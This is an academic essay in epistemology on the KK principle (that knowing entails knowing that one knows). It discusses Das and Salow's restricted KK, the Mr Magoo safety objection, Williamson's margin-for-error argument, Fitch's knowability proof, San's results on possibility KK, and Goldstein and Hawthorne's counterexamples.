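McHugh's principle holds only in normal conditions. Das and Salow also qualify theirs, drawing the qualifications from deduction. Many philosophers accept a closure principle on which anyone who knows that *p* is in a position to know any obvious logical consequence of *p*. Unlike the closure rule for P that Heylen refuted, this principle starts from a single thing that the person already knows. Das and Salow find three kinds of exception to it, all of which also apply to KK.

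Even if *q* follows from *p*, a person can't conclude *q* if it involves a concept she lacks. For example, a child without the concept of knowledge can't conclude that she knows where the cat is.

She may also be unable to use her knowledge in reasoning. Das and Salow describe someone who knows a friend's telephone number only in the sense that he can dial it without thinking, and who doesn't realize that he can. The number contains two 6s. It seems wrong to say that he is in a position to know this, or to know that he knows the number. This verdict depends partly on the account of P. If being in a position to know something just means being able to know it, he could presumably come to know these things by dialing the number and watching his finger.

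Finally, raising the question may destroy the knowledge. A lecturer knows that she will be teaching logic next year. It follows that she won't die in a traffic accident before then, but once she considers that possibility, she may no longer be sure that she will be teaching. Similarly, someone who remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup may, when asked whether he knows it, start to worry about what exactly he remembers and whether somebody could have misled him. Das and Salow observe that he can't comfortably say "Sure, Germany won, but do I know this?" If he takes the worry seriously, he also has to stop relying on his belief that Germany won.

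Few philosophers would give up closure altogether because of such cases. They would restrict it to people who are able to apply the relevant rules of deduction to what they know. Das and Salow propose the same restriction for KK:

Restricted KK is the principle that anyone who knows that *p*, and can apply KNOW to this premise, is in a position to know that she knows it.

She can apply KNOW only if she has the necessary concepts, can use her knowledge that *p* in inference, and can keep that knowledge once the question arises. Das and Salow claim that whatever restriction makes the closure principle true will also make Restricted KK true, but they don't claim that these conditions are sufficient. Being able to apply KNOW requires only that she can reason from *p*, as the woman with the address book reasons from her friends' addresses. Restricted KK would be trivial if it meant that she could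 already tell that she knew *p*.

A case from Goldstein and Hawthorne tests the comparison with deduction. Dudley wrongly thinks that believing something takes 90% confidence, when 70% is enough. He is 70% confident that he has hands, and they suppose that he knows it. But he thinks that he doesn't believe it, and therefore that he doesn't know it. They compare him to a man of six feet who is tall but thinks that only people of six foot one or more are tall. Such a man isn't in a position to know that he is tall.

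Dudley has the concept of knowledge, he can reason from the premise that he has hands, and thinking about it needn't shake his confidence that he does. He could easily conclude that he has hands or feet, but he won't conclude that he knows he has hands. Das and Salow could say that he isn't able to apply KNOW, and McHugh could say that his condition isn't normal. Either reply may be right, but the restriction would then have to exclude people for mistakes about knowledge that don't affect their deductions, so it would no longer be the restriction that closure needs.

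### Mr Magoo and the safety objection

Even someone who can apply KNOW may not gain knowledge by doing so. Many philosophers think that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. Gibbons argues that the second-order belief is at least roughly as safe as the first-order one. Someone who believes she knows that the door is open would most easily be wrong if the door were shut. But if she does know that it is open, there are no nearby situations in which she believes it is open when it is shut.

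But she could also be wrong in another way, because she could easily have had a belief that was true but wasn't knowledge. Das and Salow illustrate this with a simplified version of an argument by Timothy Williamson. Mr Magoo judges the heights of trees with good but imperfect eyesight. When he judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have made the same judgment about a tree up to 5 inches shorter.

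Suppose he is looking at a 100-inch tree. If he judges that it is at least 98 inches tall, he is right, but he could easily have made the same judgment about a 95-inch tree and been wrong, so he doesn't know it. The most he can know is that the tree is at least 95 inches tall.

Now suppose that he does know this, and applies KNOW:

1. He believes, correctly, that he knows the tree to be at least 95 inches tall.
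2. He could easily have been looking at a 98-inch tree and judged that it was at least 95 inches tall. This would still have been true.
3. But he wouldn't have known it. The most he can know about a 98-inch tree is that it is at least 93 inches tall.
4. He could have applied KNOW in that situation too, and he would then have believed falsely that he knew the tree to be at least 95 inches tall.

His actual belief that he knows therefore seems unsafe, and if knowledge must be safe, he doesn't know that he knows. He also has no obvious way to do better by thinking harder. On the same figures, the most he could know that he knows about the 100-inch tree is that it is at least 90 inches tall. The formal version of Williamson's argument generalizes this loss of precision at each step.

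Deduction doesn't have this problem. If Mr Magoo infers that the tree is at least 95 inches tall or made of plastic, his conclusion is true in every nearby situation where his premise is true.

McHugh is willing to grant that a person who knows something may be unable to form a safe belief that she knows it, and that knowledge may require safety. According to Das and Salow, he replies that there is still an interesting sense in which she is "in a position to know". Perhaps there is, but in that sense she could be in a position to know something she had no way of coming to know. Dokic and Égré also reply to Williamson, in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge* (2009). Das and Salow take them to hold that people need to leave a margin for error when judging heights, but not when reflecting on their own knowledge. Das and Salow themselves try to show that Mr Magoo's second-order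 belief is safe.

### What the belief is based on

Their reply starts from a standard refinement of safety, on which a belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong *on the same basis*. Suppose a woman sees a sheep in a field and knows that it is there. The sheep nearly escaped a moment earlier. If it had, someone would have kept her from looking and told her, falsely, that there was a sheep in the field, and she would have believed it. She still knows that there is a sheep there, because the false belief would have had a different basis.

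If the basis of Mr Magoo's second-order belief is *following* KNOW, the 98-inch tree is irrelevant, because in that situation he would only have been trying to follow KNOW and his false belief would have had a different basis. If the basis is *trying to follow* KNOW, it is the same in both situations and his belief is unsafe. Das and Salow don't think we can settle by intuition which description is correct, so they propose two constraints.

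The Generality Constraint requires describing the bases of all rule-based beliefs in the same way. If the basis of a belief formed with KNOW is trying to follow KNOW, then the basis of a belief formed with OR is trying to follow OR. Suppose the woman in the field infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. She could easily have tried to follow OR after being told the falsehood about the sheep, and if there were no cows, her conclusion would have been false. So if the basis of her belief were trying to follow OR, she wouldn't know that there is a sheep or a cow, even though she can see the sheep. Das and Salow conclude that the basis of her belief must be following OR, and so the basis of Mr Magoo's belief must be following KNOW.

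An opponent of KK could include the source of the premise in the basis. The woman's basis would then be trying to follow OR with a belief she got by looking. The nearby mistake would have come from what somebody told her, so it wouldn't count. In general, deduction from safe beliefs would be safe. But Mr Magoo looks at the tree in both situations, so his second-order belief would still be unsafe. This combination is what opponents of KK want. Williamson has proposed this kind of account for deduction.

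The Explanatory Constraint is meant to exclude it. Das and Salow think that philosophers care about safety because people who know something aren't right by coincidence. If a man prays for a dry wedding day and gets one, this is a coincidence unless something explains why the prayer and the weather went together. Likewise, when a belief is knowledge, its basis should help explain why it is true. The woman's belief about the sheep or cow is true because she deduced it from something she knew. How she learned her premise is extra detail, since she would also have been right if she had known it from reliable testimony instead of by looking. Das and Salow compare this to explaining why a ball ended up at the bottom of a basin, where the exact point on the rim where it started is also extra detail.

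This seems a delicate consideration to rest so much on. "She saw the sheep" is a perfectly good explanation of why she is right, even if a more general one is available. Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *Safety, Closure, and Extended Methods*, have a more direct argument against including the source of the premise. Suppose that a woman believes it will rain because she read the forecast. She then consults tea leaves, which lead her to believe that she formed her belief about the rain by reading the forecast. She conjoins the two beliefs ("it will rain, and I believe so because I read the forecast") and infers the second from the conjunction. On Williamson's account, the method behind her final belief includes reading the forecast, so she couldn't have reached that belief by this method unless it was true, which makes it safe. If safety is enough for knowledge, she knows where her belief about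 the rain came from, even though she used tea leaves to find out.

This helps Das and Salow against one rival but shows a weakness in their own reply. The woman's belief is safe only because its supposed basis already includes the fact that makes it true. Following KNOW is safe for the same reason, since it includes knowing that *p*. If safety guaranteed in this way counts for little in the tea-leaf case, it is unclear how much it counts for in Mr Magoo's. Das and Salow accept that a safe belief may not be knowledge, and that a full defence of Restricted KK would have to show that the belief lacks nothing else knowledge requires.

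Making the basis depend on whether the person knows her premises also causes a problem. Goldstein and Hawthorne describe Alice, who has learned from a reliable informant that three of her four brothers went to the movies. She guesses from tea leaves that the fourth went too, and he did. She infers that all four went, and from this that at least three did. She seems to know that at least three went. But she didn't know that all four did, so she was only trying to follow a rule when she drew her last conclusion. She could easily have used tea leaves for all her brothers and been wrong. Goldstein and Hawthorne use the case against a modified version of Williamson's account, but Das and Salow would also need to explain what her belief is based on.

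Other philosophers disagree about whether safety and closure are compatible. *Finding Closure for Safety* supports the view that they are and, like Das and Salow, makes a person's method depend partly on things outside her head. Dutant and Rosenkranz, in *Safety's Coordination Problems*, argue that if knowledge is just safe belief, it is hard to secure even the step from knowing "*p* and *q*" to knowing *p*. They point out that nobody can turn a belief that *p* into knowledge by conjoining it with an unrelated belief and then inferring *p* from the conjunction. To rule this out, a theory must ensure that a person who conjoins two beliefs knows the conjunction only if she knew both conjuncts, and they argue that theories of safety can't do this. If they are right, the sheep case may reveal a fault in safety rather than in the idea that the basis is trying to follow OR. But Mr Magoo's opponents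 would then also have less reason to rely on safety.

### Whether the reply succeeds

Das and Salow expect opponents to reject the Generality Constraint. Deduction and KNOW do differ, since "there is a sheep" supports "there is a sheep or a cow" but is poor evidence that anybody knows there is a sheep. They admit that without the constraint they have no argument that Mr Magoo's belief is safe. But they reply that his critics would have no argument that it is unsafe either, because nobody could then say what the belief was based on.

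Mr Magoo's critics could appeal directly to the intuition that the same reasoning might easily have led him to a false conclusion. Das and Salow don't trust this intuition, because they think the sheep case shows that whether two pieces of reasoning are the same can depend on whether the person knew her premises. But the sheep case doesn't quite show this. The woman's mistake would have started with what somebody told her, while her actual reasoning started with what she saw, so it is easy to accept that the two pieces of reasoning differ. Mr Magoo, by contrast, looks at a tree in both situations, judges that it is at least 95 inches tall, and concludes that he knows this. His judgment about the tree is true both times, and only a difference in the tree's height would make him wrong that he knows it.

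The reply therefore defends against the safety objection but doesn't prove that Mr Magoo knows that he knows. It shows that the objection depends on a disputable claim about what second-order beliefs are based on, and that a person who is reliable but not reliably reliable can still know that she knows. Das and Salow come close to this assessment when they say that, without the Generality Constraint, safety supports neither side.

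They trace the remaining disagreement to a question about psychology. When Mr Magoo concludes that he knows the tree is at least 95 inches tall, he might be basing this on his knowledge about the tree, as Gibbons would say, or only on his belief about it. Philosophers who think that knowledge explains things that belief alone does not will tend to agree with Gibbons. Those who think that Magoo's belief explains all his further thoughts will say that he would have reached the same conclusion, for the same reason, in front of the 98-inch tree.

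## Formal arguments against the weaker principles

The dispute over Mr Magoo was about whether his belief that he knows is safe. Timothy Williamson's best-known argument against KK instead supposes that the knower understands how poor her eyesight is. If KK were true, she could use this understanding to rule out every height a tree might have, including its actual height.

### The margin-for-error argument

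San, in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, gives a short version. A woman looks from a distance at a tree that is 100 inches tall. She can see that it isn't 102 inches tall, but she can't tell it from a tree one inch taller or shorter. If the tree were 101 inches tall, then for all she knew it would be 102. So if she knows that it isn't 102 inches tall, it isn't 101 inches tall either. The same holds for other heights, and she knows all this about herself. The argument then runs:

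1. She knows that the tree isn't 102 inches tall.
2. By occurrent KK, she knows that she knows this.
3. She knows that if she knows it isn't 102 inches tall, it isn't 101. So she knows that it isn't 101.
4. By occurrent KK again, she knows that she knows that it isn't 101.
5. She knows that if she knows it isn't 101 inches tall, it isn't 100. So she knows that it isn't 100.

But the tree is 100 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson concludes that KK is false and that she doesn't know that she knows the tree isn't 102 inches tall.

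The argument assumes that she draws the relevant conclusions from what she knows, which real people often fail to do. Williamson, in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, thinks this idealization is harmless. If KK fails even for a perfect reasoner, he argues, it is unlikely to hold for ordinary people, since being worse at logic would not help them satisfy it.

He traces the failure to a familiar fact about perception. In a long row of people arranged by height, an observer may be unable to tell any neighbours apart, although she can tell the first person from the last. In the standard models of knowledge, a person knows whatever is true in every situation she can't rule out. KK holds in such a model only if "can't rule out" is transitive, and in the tree example it isn't. If the tree is 100 inches tall, she can't rule out 101, and if it is 101, she can't rule out 102. But if it is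 100, she can rule out 102.

Defenders of KK have built more complicated models in which the principle holds. In response, Williamson considers someone looking at a one-handed clock with an unmarked face. He argues that KK still fails in any model of this case, however complicated, that treats every position of the hand alike and meets a few other general conditions.

Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, accepts that the woman can know her margin for error but denies that she can use this knowledge twice. He compares her with students who have two teachers. Aya tells them that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob tells them that if they know *from Aya* that there is no quiz on some day, there is none the next day either. They can work out that there is no quiz on Tuesday, but they can't then rule out Wednesday, because they didn't learn about Tuesday from Aya alone.

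Likewise, the margin limits only what the woman can know by looking. Her knowledge that the tree isn't 101 inches tall came partly from reasoning, so the margin no longer applies and line 5 fails. Williamson could reply that all knowledge has some margin for error, including knowledge by inference. Cohen answers that even then the margin needn't always be the same, and nobody has said what it would be for knowledge that comes from both looking and reasoning.

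### A knower who has nothing left to find out

The argument fails at an earlier step against positional KK, because line 1 implies only that the woman is in a position to know that she knows. As Carter explains, Williamson fills the gap by considering someone who has acquired all the knowledge she is in a position to acquire. For her, positional KK and occurrent KK coincide, and the argument succeeds as before. Positional KK is supposed to hold for every knower, so one such person would be enough to refute it.

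It is doubtful that anyone could have nothing left to find out. Finding things out can change what a person is in a position to know. For instance, once Heylen has counted his books, he can no longer learn that he doesn't know whether their number is even. That doesn't show that such a knower is impossible, because what he can no longer learn is no longer true. The possibility of such a knower is harder to defend if "in a position to know" means "can know". Anyone who is free to thump the table or not can know that she is thumping it and can know that she isn't, but she can't know both.

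Williamson needs a much weaker assumption. In his parallel argument about a person who slowly warms up over a morning, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, he supposes only that she thinks hard about how cold she feels, and so knows everything she is in a position to know about how cold she feels. In the case of the tree, the woman needs to have considered only whether she knows that it isn't 102 inches tall and whether she knows that it isn't 101. There seems to be no reason why she couldn't consider both.

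A defender of positional KK could still say that considering the first question changes the answer to the second. Suppose the woman starts with only what she can see, realizes that she knows the tree isn't 102 inches tall, and infers that it isn't 101. Given the margin, if she knows that it isn't 101 inches tall, then it isn't 100. But it is 100, so either she couldn't have made the inference or the margin doesn't limit what she can know by thinking. The defender will choose the second option, as Cohen does.

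Williamson holds that someone who can't discriminate between two heights is not even in a position to know the difference "in that way", and he therefore thinks that his cases count directly against positional KK. But Cohen can accept that premise if "in that way" means by looking. Carter makes a stronger assumption, that a person with inexact knowledge isn't in a position to know anything more precise at all. On that assumption, even the woman's first inference goes beyond what she is in a position to know.

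The stronger assumption seems plausible here. The woman can also see that the tree isn't 98 inches tall, and the margin works in both directions. If she knew that her eyesight ruled out 98 and 102, she could use the margin once on each side to rule out 99 and 101. She would then know the tree's exact height in whole inches, which she can't tell by sight from the neighbouring heights, just by thinking about how bad her eyesight is. This problem is harder to see in Cohen's own example because his Magoo rules out only a position 17 minutes away from the clock hand's actual position, so a single use of the margin tells him little.

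The result is less striking if she knows only that her margin is at least some small amount, which is all Carter's version requires. A defender could also say that a precise list of the heights she can rule out by looking would be very informative, like an instrument reading. That is true, but it is hard to believe that everyone who looks at a tree is in a position to have one.

### Fitch's proof

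Possibility KK is a weaker principle, on which anyone who knows *p* could know that she knows it (K*p* → ◇KK*p*). If "possibly" covers everything that could have happened, it includes cases in which the woman has perfect eyesight, so the margin looks irrelevant.

But some truths can't be known even by someone with perfect faculties. Frederic Fitch published the standard proof in 1963, though Alonzo Church had found it earlier while writing an anonymous referee's report. Suppose that every truth is knowable, so that *p* → ◇K*p* for every *p*. Suppose also that there is some truth *p* that a person doesn't know. Then *p* ∧ ¬K*p* is true, so it must be knowable too, which means that ◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). But, as with Heylen's books, nobody can know both halves together, because knowing the first would make the second false. So if every truth is knowable, she already knows every truth, which is absurd.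 According to Heylen, most attempts to avoid the paradox restrict the claim that every truth is knowable, so that it doesn't apply to statements like *p* ∧ ¬K*p*.

San points out that possibility KK is already a restricted version of that claim, because it applies only to truths about what someone knows. But a similar proof applies to it. Suppose someone knows the statement "*p*, but I don't know that I know that *p*." By possibility KK, she could know that she knows this statement. She would then know that she knows *p*, which would make the second half of the statement false, yet she would also know that the second half is true. Possibility KK therefore implies that nobody ever knows such a statement, or any similar statement about a higher level of knowledge, so a critic needs an example of someone who does.

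### The tree again

San first shows that possibility KK doesn't imply occurrent KK. San starts with a model of the tree in which KK fails, and adds situations in which the woman's powers of discrimination are better. With the right additions, possibility KK holds throughout the model while KK still fails. In such models her eyesight is limited, but for all she knows it isn't.

In arguing against possibility KK, San therefore assumes that the subject knows about her limits, knows that she knows about them, and so on through many levels. San also assumes that the subject knows two ordinary things, that the tree isn't 1 inch tall and that, for all she knows, it is 100 inches tall. The margin runs upwards in this version, so if she knows the tree isn't 1 inch tall, it isn't 2 inches tall. "Hundredth-order knowledge" means knowing that one knows that one knows, and so on, with "know" repeated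 a hundred times.

1. If she had hundredth-order knowledge that the tree isn't 1 inch tall, she would have ninety-ninth-order knowledge that it isn't 2 inches tall, ninety-eighth-order knowledge that it isn't 3, and eventually first-order knowledge that it isn't 100.
2. She knows that line 1 is true, because she has enough levels of knowledge of her margin.
3. She also knows that she doesn't know that it isn't 100 inches tall.
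4. So she knows this: "The tree isn't 1 inch tall, but I don't have hundredth-order knowledge that it isn't."
5. Applying possibility KK 99 times, it is possible for her to have hundredth-order knowledge of the whole statement in line 4.
6. She would then both have and lack hundredth-order knowledge that the tree isn't 1 inch tall, which is impossible.

A defender of possibility KK can reply that nobody has a hundred levels of knowledge about her own eyesight. The principle implies that someone *could* have them, but not that anyone does. San finds this reply natural but leaves open whether it succeeds.

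The reply is weaker than it looks, because possibility KK applies to everything the woman knows taken together. With the first set of numbers, suppose she knows three things, each only to the first order: that the tree isn't 102 inches tall, that for all she knows it is 100, and that the margin holds. Two applications of possibility KK imply that she could have third-order knowledge of all three. In that situation, her third-order knowledge that the tree isn't 102 inches tall would give her second-order knowledge that it isn't 101, and so first-order knowledge that it isn't 100. This contradicts the second thing she knows, which would still be true in that situation: that for all she knows, the tree is 100 inches tall.

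So a single level of knowledge of the margin is enough to create a problem for possibility KK. The defender could deny that San knows all three things at once, or say that in the imagined situation she might fail to draw the conclusions. The second answer requires giving up the assumption that San is an ideal reasoner. That may be reasonable for people, but it would be odd if possibility KK held only for those who reason badly.

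These arguments also threaten positional KK unless people can be in a position to know what they couldn't possibly know. Most accounts say they can't, in which case positional KK implies possibility KK. Fawell, in *Interrogating the Linguistic Argument for KK*, is less sure. In his example, Anita has excellent evidence for a truth she doesn't believe. He finds it plausible that she is in a position to know the statement "this is true, and I don't know it", since her evidence for both halves could hardly be better, even though nobody could know such a statement about themselves. If he is right, positional KK can survive the refutation of possibility KK, but its defenders must give up the idea that a person in a position to know something can come to know it.

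### Knowing what one doesn't know

KK's negative counterpart is the principle that if someone doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't know it (¬K*p* → K¬K*p*). Hardly anyone accepts this. A woman who wrongly believes that Timbuktu is the capital of Mali thinks she knows it, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

The negative counterpart of KK can be weakened in the same way, to the principle that whoever doesn't know something could know that she doesn't (¬K*p* → ◇K¬K*p*). This looks harmless, since somebody could show the woman a map, and she would then know that she doesn't know that Timbuktu is the capital.

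Yet San proves that this principle and possibility KK together imply both of the strong principles. Let M*p* mean that, for all the subject knows, *p*; that is, she doesn't know that *p* is false (¬K¬*p*). San first shows that if *p* is true, she knows that she knows that, for all she knows, *p* (*p* → KKM*p*). Suppose this fails for some *p*, and let *q* be the counterexample, *p* ∧ ¬KKM*p*.

1. *q*, by assumption.
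2. M*q*. Since *q* is true, she doesn't know that it is false.
3. ◇KM*q*, by the weakened negative principle, because M*q* says that there is something she doesn't know.
4. ◇◇◇KKKM*q*, by possibility KK, used twice.
5. ◇◇◇(KKKM*p* ∧ KKKM¬KKM*p*), taking the two halves of *q* separately.
6. ◇◇◇(KKKM*p* ∧ KKK¬KKKM*p*), because "for all she knows, not" means the same as "she doesn't know that".
7. ◇◇◇(KKKM*p* ∧ ¬KKKM*p*), because knowledge requires truth.

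The last line is a contradiction, so there is no counterexample. The second stage gets from this result to occurrent KK:

1. *p* → KM*p*. This follows from the first stage by dropping a K.
2. MK*p* → *p*. This is line 1 applied to ¬*p* and turned round.
3. KKMK*p* → KK*p*, because an ideal reasoner knows what follows from what she knows.
4. K*p* → KKMK*p*. This is the result of the first stage, applied to K*p* instead of *p*.
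5. K*p* → KK*p*, from lines 3 and 4.

The strong negative principle then follows. If she doesn't know *p*, line 1 implies that she knows that she doesn't know that she knows *p*. Given KK, anyone who doesn't know that she knows *p* doesn't know *p*. So she knows that she doesn't know *p*.

Anyone who accepts possibility KK but rejects the strong negative principle must therefore also reject the weakened one. This concession is limited, because the proof relies on the weakened principle only for a contrived statement about what the woman knows about her own knowledge. A defender could restrict the principle to exclude such statements, much as philosophers restrict the claim that every truth is knowable. Under the restricted principle, the woman could still find out that she doesn't know the capital of Mali.

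People who reject KK can accept either weakened principle or neither. San tests the weakened negative principle on a brain in a vat, deceived by false experiences. The brain doesn't know that it isn't in a vat. Suppose it knows that anyone who isn't in a vat knows that she isn't. If it also knew that it didn't know this about itself, it could infer that it was in a vat. Such a brain presumably can't tell that it is in one, so the strong negative principle fails. But the weakened principle fails only if the brain *couldn't possibly* know about its situation, which is harder to establish. It might have some reliable faculties, or learn the truth by divine revelation.

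### What the result means for self-tests

A procedure for checking whether a person knows a given statement might work by searching everything stored in her memory. If it gave the right answer for every statement, and she could always come to know that answer, then whenever she knew something she could know that she did, and whenever she didn't she could know that too. Both weakened principles would then be true, and by San's proof so would both strong ones.

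The strong negative principle is false, so no procedure can have all three features. San concludes that a self-test that always gives an answer must sometimes give either a wrong answer about whether the person knows something or a correct answer that can't become knowledge. San stresses that this limit comes from logic and would apply even to creatures much better at introspection than we are.

The proof assumes that knowledge requires truth, which nobody disputes, and that the person is an ideal reasoner who knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what she knows. San proves elsewhere that the conclusion follows from much weaker assumptions.

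The procedure must also work for every statement, including elaborate ones about the person's own knowledge, such as *q* in the proof. So San's result doesn't rule out a perfect test of whether someone knows the capitals of the world.

Finally, the proof assumes that the two weakened principles hold in every possible situation, not just for one person in the actual one. The result is therefore consistent with a self-test that never actually makes a mistake but could have made one. It is also consistent with a self-test that could not make a mistake but sometimes declines to answer.

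## When the knower has good reason to doubt that she knows

The knowers in the formal arguments reason perfectly and understand how good their eyesight is. Ordinary people are often unsure what knowledge is, and some have studied KK and concluded that it is false. Goldstein and Hawthorne use such people as counterexamples.

### Dudley and Agnes

Dudley says that he knows he has hands but doesn't *100-know* it. To 1-know something is to know it, to 2-know it is to know that one knows it, and so on. Goldstein and Hawthorne assume that Dudley says only what he believes, and that he never believes something he knows to be false. They then argue as follows:

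1. Dudley says that he doesn't 100-know he has hands, so he believes that he doesn't.
2. He therefore doesn't know that he 100-knows it.
3. But he does know that he has hands. By occurrent KK, applied a hundred times, he knows that he 100-knows it.

The last two lines contradict each other, so occurrent KK is false. The case of Agnes raises the same problem. When someone asks her whether she 100-knows she has hands, she stays silent because she is unsure. Agnes answers questions when she knows the answer, so she doesn't know that she 100-knows she has hands.

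Goldstein and Hawthorne compare knowledge with love. Agnes isn't sure whether loving someone requires enjoying his company as well as wishing him well. She wishes her friend Boris well but doesn't enjoy his company, so she doesn't know whether she loves him. If she is equally unsure what knowledge requires, she may not know what she knows. This differs from the familiar objection that a person can have a reliable belief without knowing that it is reliable, because Agnes doesn't know whether knowledge requires reliability.

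A defender of occurrent KK could deny that Dudley and Agnes know they have hands, but it is hard to believe that people lose such knowledge by disagreeing with a philosophical principle. Other defenders reply that Dudley knows in one frame of mind what he denies in another. Another possible explanation of Agnes's silence is that she knows the answer but doesn't know that she knows it. Defenders of occurrent KK can't use this explanation, because on their view nobody is ever in that state.

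Neither case counts against positional KK. Someone can be in a position to apply for a promotion but unwilling to apply. Likewise, Dudley can be in a position to know something he refuses to believe. He may even be right that he doesn't 100-know he has hands, since hardly anybody has formed the beliefs this requires.

### Justine

*Doubly positional KK* is the principle that anyone in a position to know something is in a position to know that she is in that position:

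P*p* → PP*p*, for every *p*.

Unlike positional KK, this principle can be applied repeatedly to its own results. If it is true, anyone in a position to know that she has hands is also in a *100-position* to know this, meaning that P applies a hundred times. She is also in a position to know that she is in a 100-position to know this.

Goldstein and Hawthorne's counterexample is Justine, who has read a series of brilliant papers against KK. The papers give her good evidence that she isn't in a 100-position to know that she has hands, and she is justified in believing that she isn't. If doubly positional KK is true, her evidence is misleading, but a justified belief can be false.

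The argument then needs a premise connecting justification with P:

If someone is justified in believing something, she is not in a position to know that it is false.

To support this premise, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine that Justine suddenly comes to believe that she *is* in a 100-position, while her evidence stays the same. She wouldn't know it, because her evidence is against it. They add that she would only be guessing, and could easily have guessed the other way.

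They think that Agnes's case is also a problem for doubly positional KK, since she has no good evidence about what it takes to be in a 100-position. This is less convincing, because Agnes can't tell whether she loves Boris only because he clearly fails one of the conditions she is unsure about. Her knowledge that she has hands doesn't clearly fail any condition she is likely to take seriously, so she might be able to tell that she has it without settling what knowledge is. The analogy works better for the hundredth level, where it is much less clear what the conditions are or whether she meets them.

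### Testing the premise

The premise is plausible on the conservative reading of P, which holds a person's present evidence fixed, but false on the liberal reading, which lets further reasoning change her evidence. Sam, the logic student, is justified in believing his professor, yet he could work out the proof, so he is in a position to know that the professor is wrong. Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that the liberal reading threatens this part of their argument, but reply that a principle read this way explains too little.

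The premise also fails on Rosenkranz's account, on which what a person is in a position to know depends on what she would know if she did the best she is in a position to do to decide the question. Suppose Albert, still in his chair, has heard a reliable forecast of a dry day. He is justified in believing that it isn't raining, but he could get up, look out of the window and learn that it is.

Immerman describes being in a position to know in two ways, which give the same result for most people but not for Justine. He says it means having the epistemic properties that knowledge requires, and he compares this with David Chalmers's definition, on which a person is in a position to know something if she could come to know it later without acquiring more empirical information. Justine may lack one of the required properties now, because she has strong contrary evidence. But she might find the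 mistakes in the papers just by thinking about them, and she would then satisfy Chalmers's definition.

So the argument doesn't refute the liberal reading. But that doesn't show that doubly positional KK is right about what Justine is in a position to know. Sam needs only ten minutes and a method he has already learned, whereas Justine may have no method for finding any mistakes in the papers. Professional philosophers who have looked for such mistakes still disagree about whether there are any.

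In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies offers a different way to avoid the problem. He argues that people can have misleading evidence about how well they have *responded* to their evidence, but never about what it supports. If someone's evidence makes a claim 90% probable, it also makes it certain that the claim is 90% probable. So if being in a position to know depended only on what a person's evidence supports, no paper could justify Justine in a false belief about whether she is in that position. But being in a position to know usually also depends on truth, and perhaps on reliability, and evidence can certainly be misleading about those.

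### Whether knowledge survives evidence against it

Justine's doubts about the hundredth level don't bear on positional KK, which implies only that if she knows that she has hands, she is in a position to know that she knows it. To attack that principle, a critic needs an example of someone who knows *p* despite having strong evidence that she doesn't. Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a version of Justine with such evidence, but many philosophers think that the evidence would also destroy her knowledge of *p*. If so, positional KK wouldn't apply to her.

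In *Unreasonable knowledge*, Lasonen Aarnio (2010) argues that first-order knowledge can survive good reason to doubt that one has it. Suzy looks at a red object and knows that it is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, wrongly, that the object is under a red light that would make anything look red. Suzy ignores this and keeps believing that the object is red. Lasonen Aarnio points out that Suzy could not easily have been wrong when she looked, and that keeping the belief need not make it less safe. Suzy is unreasonable, since people who ignore such warnings tend to end up with false beliefs, but a policy that is bad in general can still preserve knowledge in a particular case.

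Smithies disagrees. His example is a pilot who correctly calculates that he has enough fuel for a detour over the Grand Canyon. A faulty instrument then warns him that he is short of oxygen. A lack of oxygen could impair his arithmetic without his noticing. The calculation is still sound, so his evidence supports the conclusion. But a pilot who ignored this warning would also ignore a co-pilot who pointed out a real mistake. According to Smithies, such a pilot doesn't base his belief on the evidence in the way that knowledge requires, so even before the warning he didn't know that he had enough fuel. A more open-minded pilot did know, but he loses this knowledge when the warning leads him to give up his belief.

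Neither view fully supports the critic. If Smithies is right, a person with strong evidence that she doesn't know *p* will often lack first-order knowledge, so positional KK won't apply. If Lasonen Aarnio is right, first-order knowledge can survive, but then it is hard to see why second-order knowledge couldn't survive too. Lasonen Aarnio raises this point herself, and asks why someone in Suzy's position couldn't keep knowledge at any number of further levels. Even if Suzy hadn't yet formed the second-order belief, she could form it without guessing by following KNOW, the rule that takes a person from *p* to the belief that she knows *p*.

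The critic therefore has to explain how evidence could make second-order knowledge unattainable without destroying first-order knowledge. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, gives a model of first-order knowledge without second-order knowledge. Suppose that a woman could be in any of 101 situations, all equally likely before she has any evidence. If she is in the first, her evidence rules out only the last. If she is in any of the 99 in between, it rules out nothing. Let *p* be "I am not in the last situation".

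In fact she is in the first situation, so she knows *p*. But for all she knows, she could be in any of the first 100, and in 99 of those she wouldn't know *p*. So on her evidence *p* is certain, but the probability that she *knows* *p* is 1%. With more situations in the middle, that probability could be as low as we like.

Unlike Justine, this woman is an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion she can, so the liberal reading doesn't help her. But the model doesn't give the critic an independent argument, because KK's defenders reject its structure. As with the woman looking at the tree, the relation between a situation and the possibilities she can't rule out in it isn't transitive. Williamson shows that in models of this kind where KK holds, anyone who knows *p* has evidence that makes it certain that she knows *p*. A defender will therefore first ask why the model fits any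 real person, which leads back to the dispute about margins for error.

Williamson also mentions a more lifelike case from Colin Radford. A student answers questions about English history correctly but thinks he is guessing, because he has completely forgotten the lessons in which he learned the answers. His evidence may make it extremely improbable that he ever had such lessons. If he knows the answers, he knows them despite having excellent evidence that he doesn't. But Williamson concedes that philosophers who think knowledge depends more on the person's own perspective can deny that he knows.

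### Mistakes about what knowledge takes

Dudley mistakenly thinks that belief requires 90% confidence, when it requires only 70%. Because of this mistake, he knows that he has hands but isn't in a position to know that he knows it, which counts against positional KK.

Goldstein and Hawthorne give a parallel case about evidence. Dudley has seen 30 ravens, all of them black, which is enough to know that all ravens are black. But he thinks it takes 40. They conclude that he is in a position to know that all ravens are black but isn't in a position to know that he is in that position. This counts against doubly positional KK. It doesn't yet count against positional KK, because Dudley might be waiting to see ten more ravens before he makes up his mind. If he concluded now that all ravens are black, and so came to know it, his mistake would also prevent him from recognizing that he knew it.

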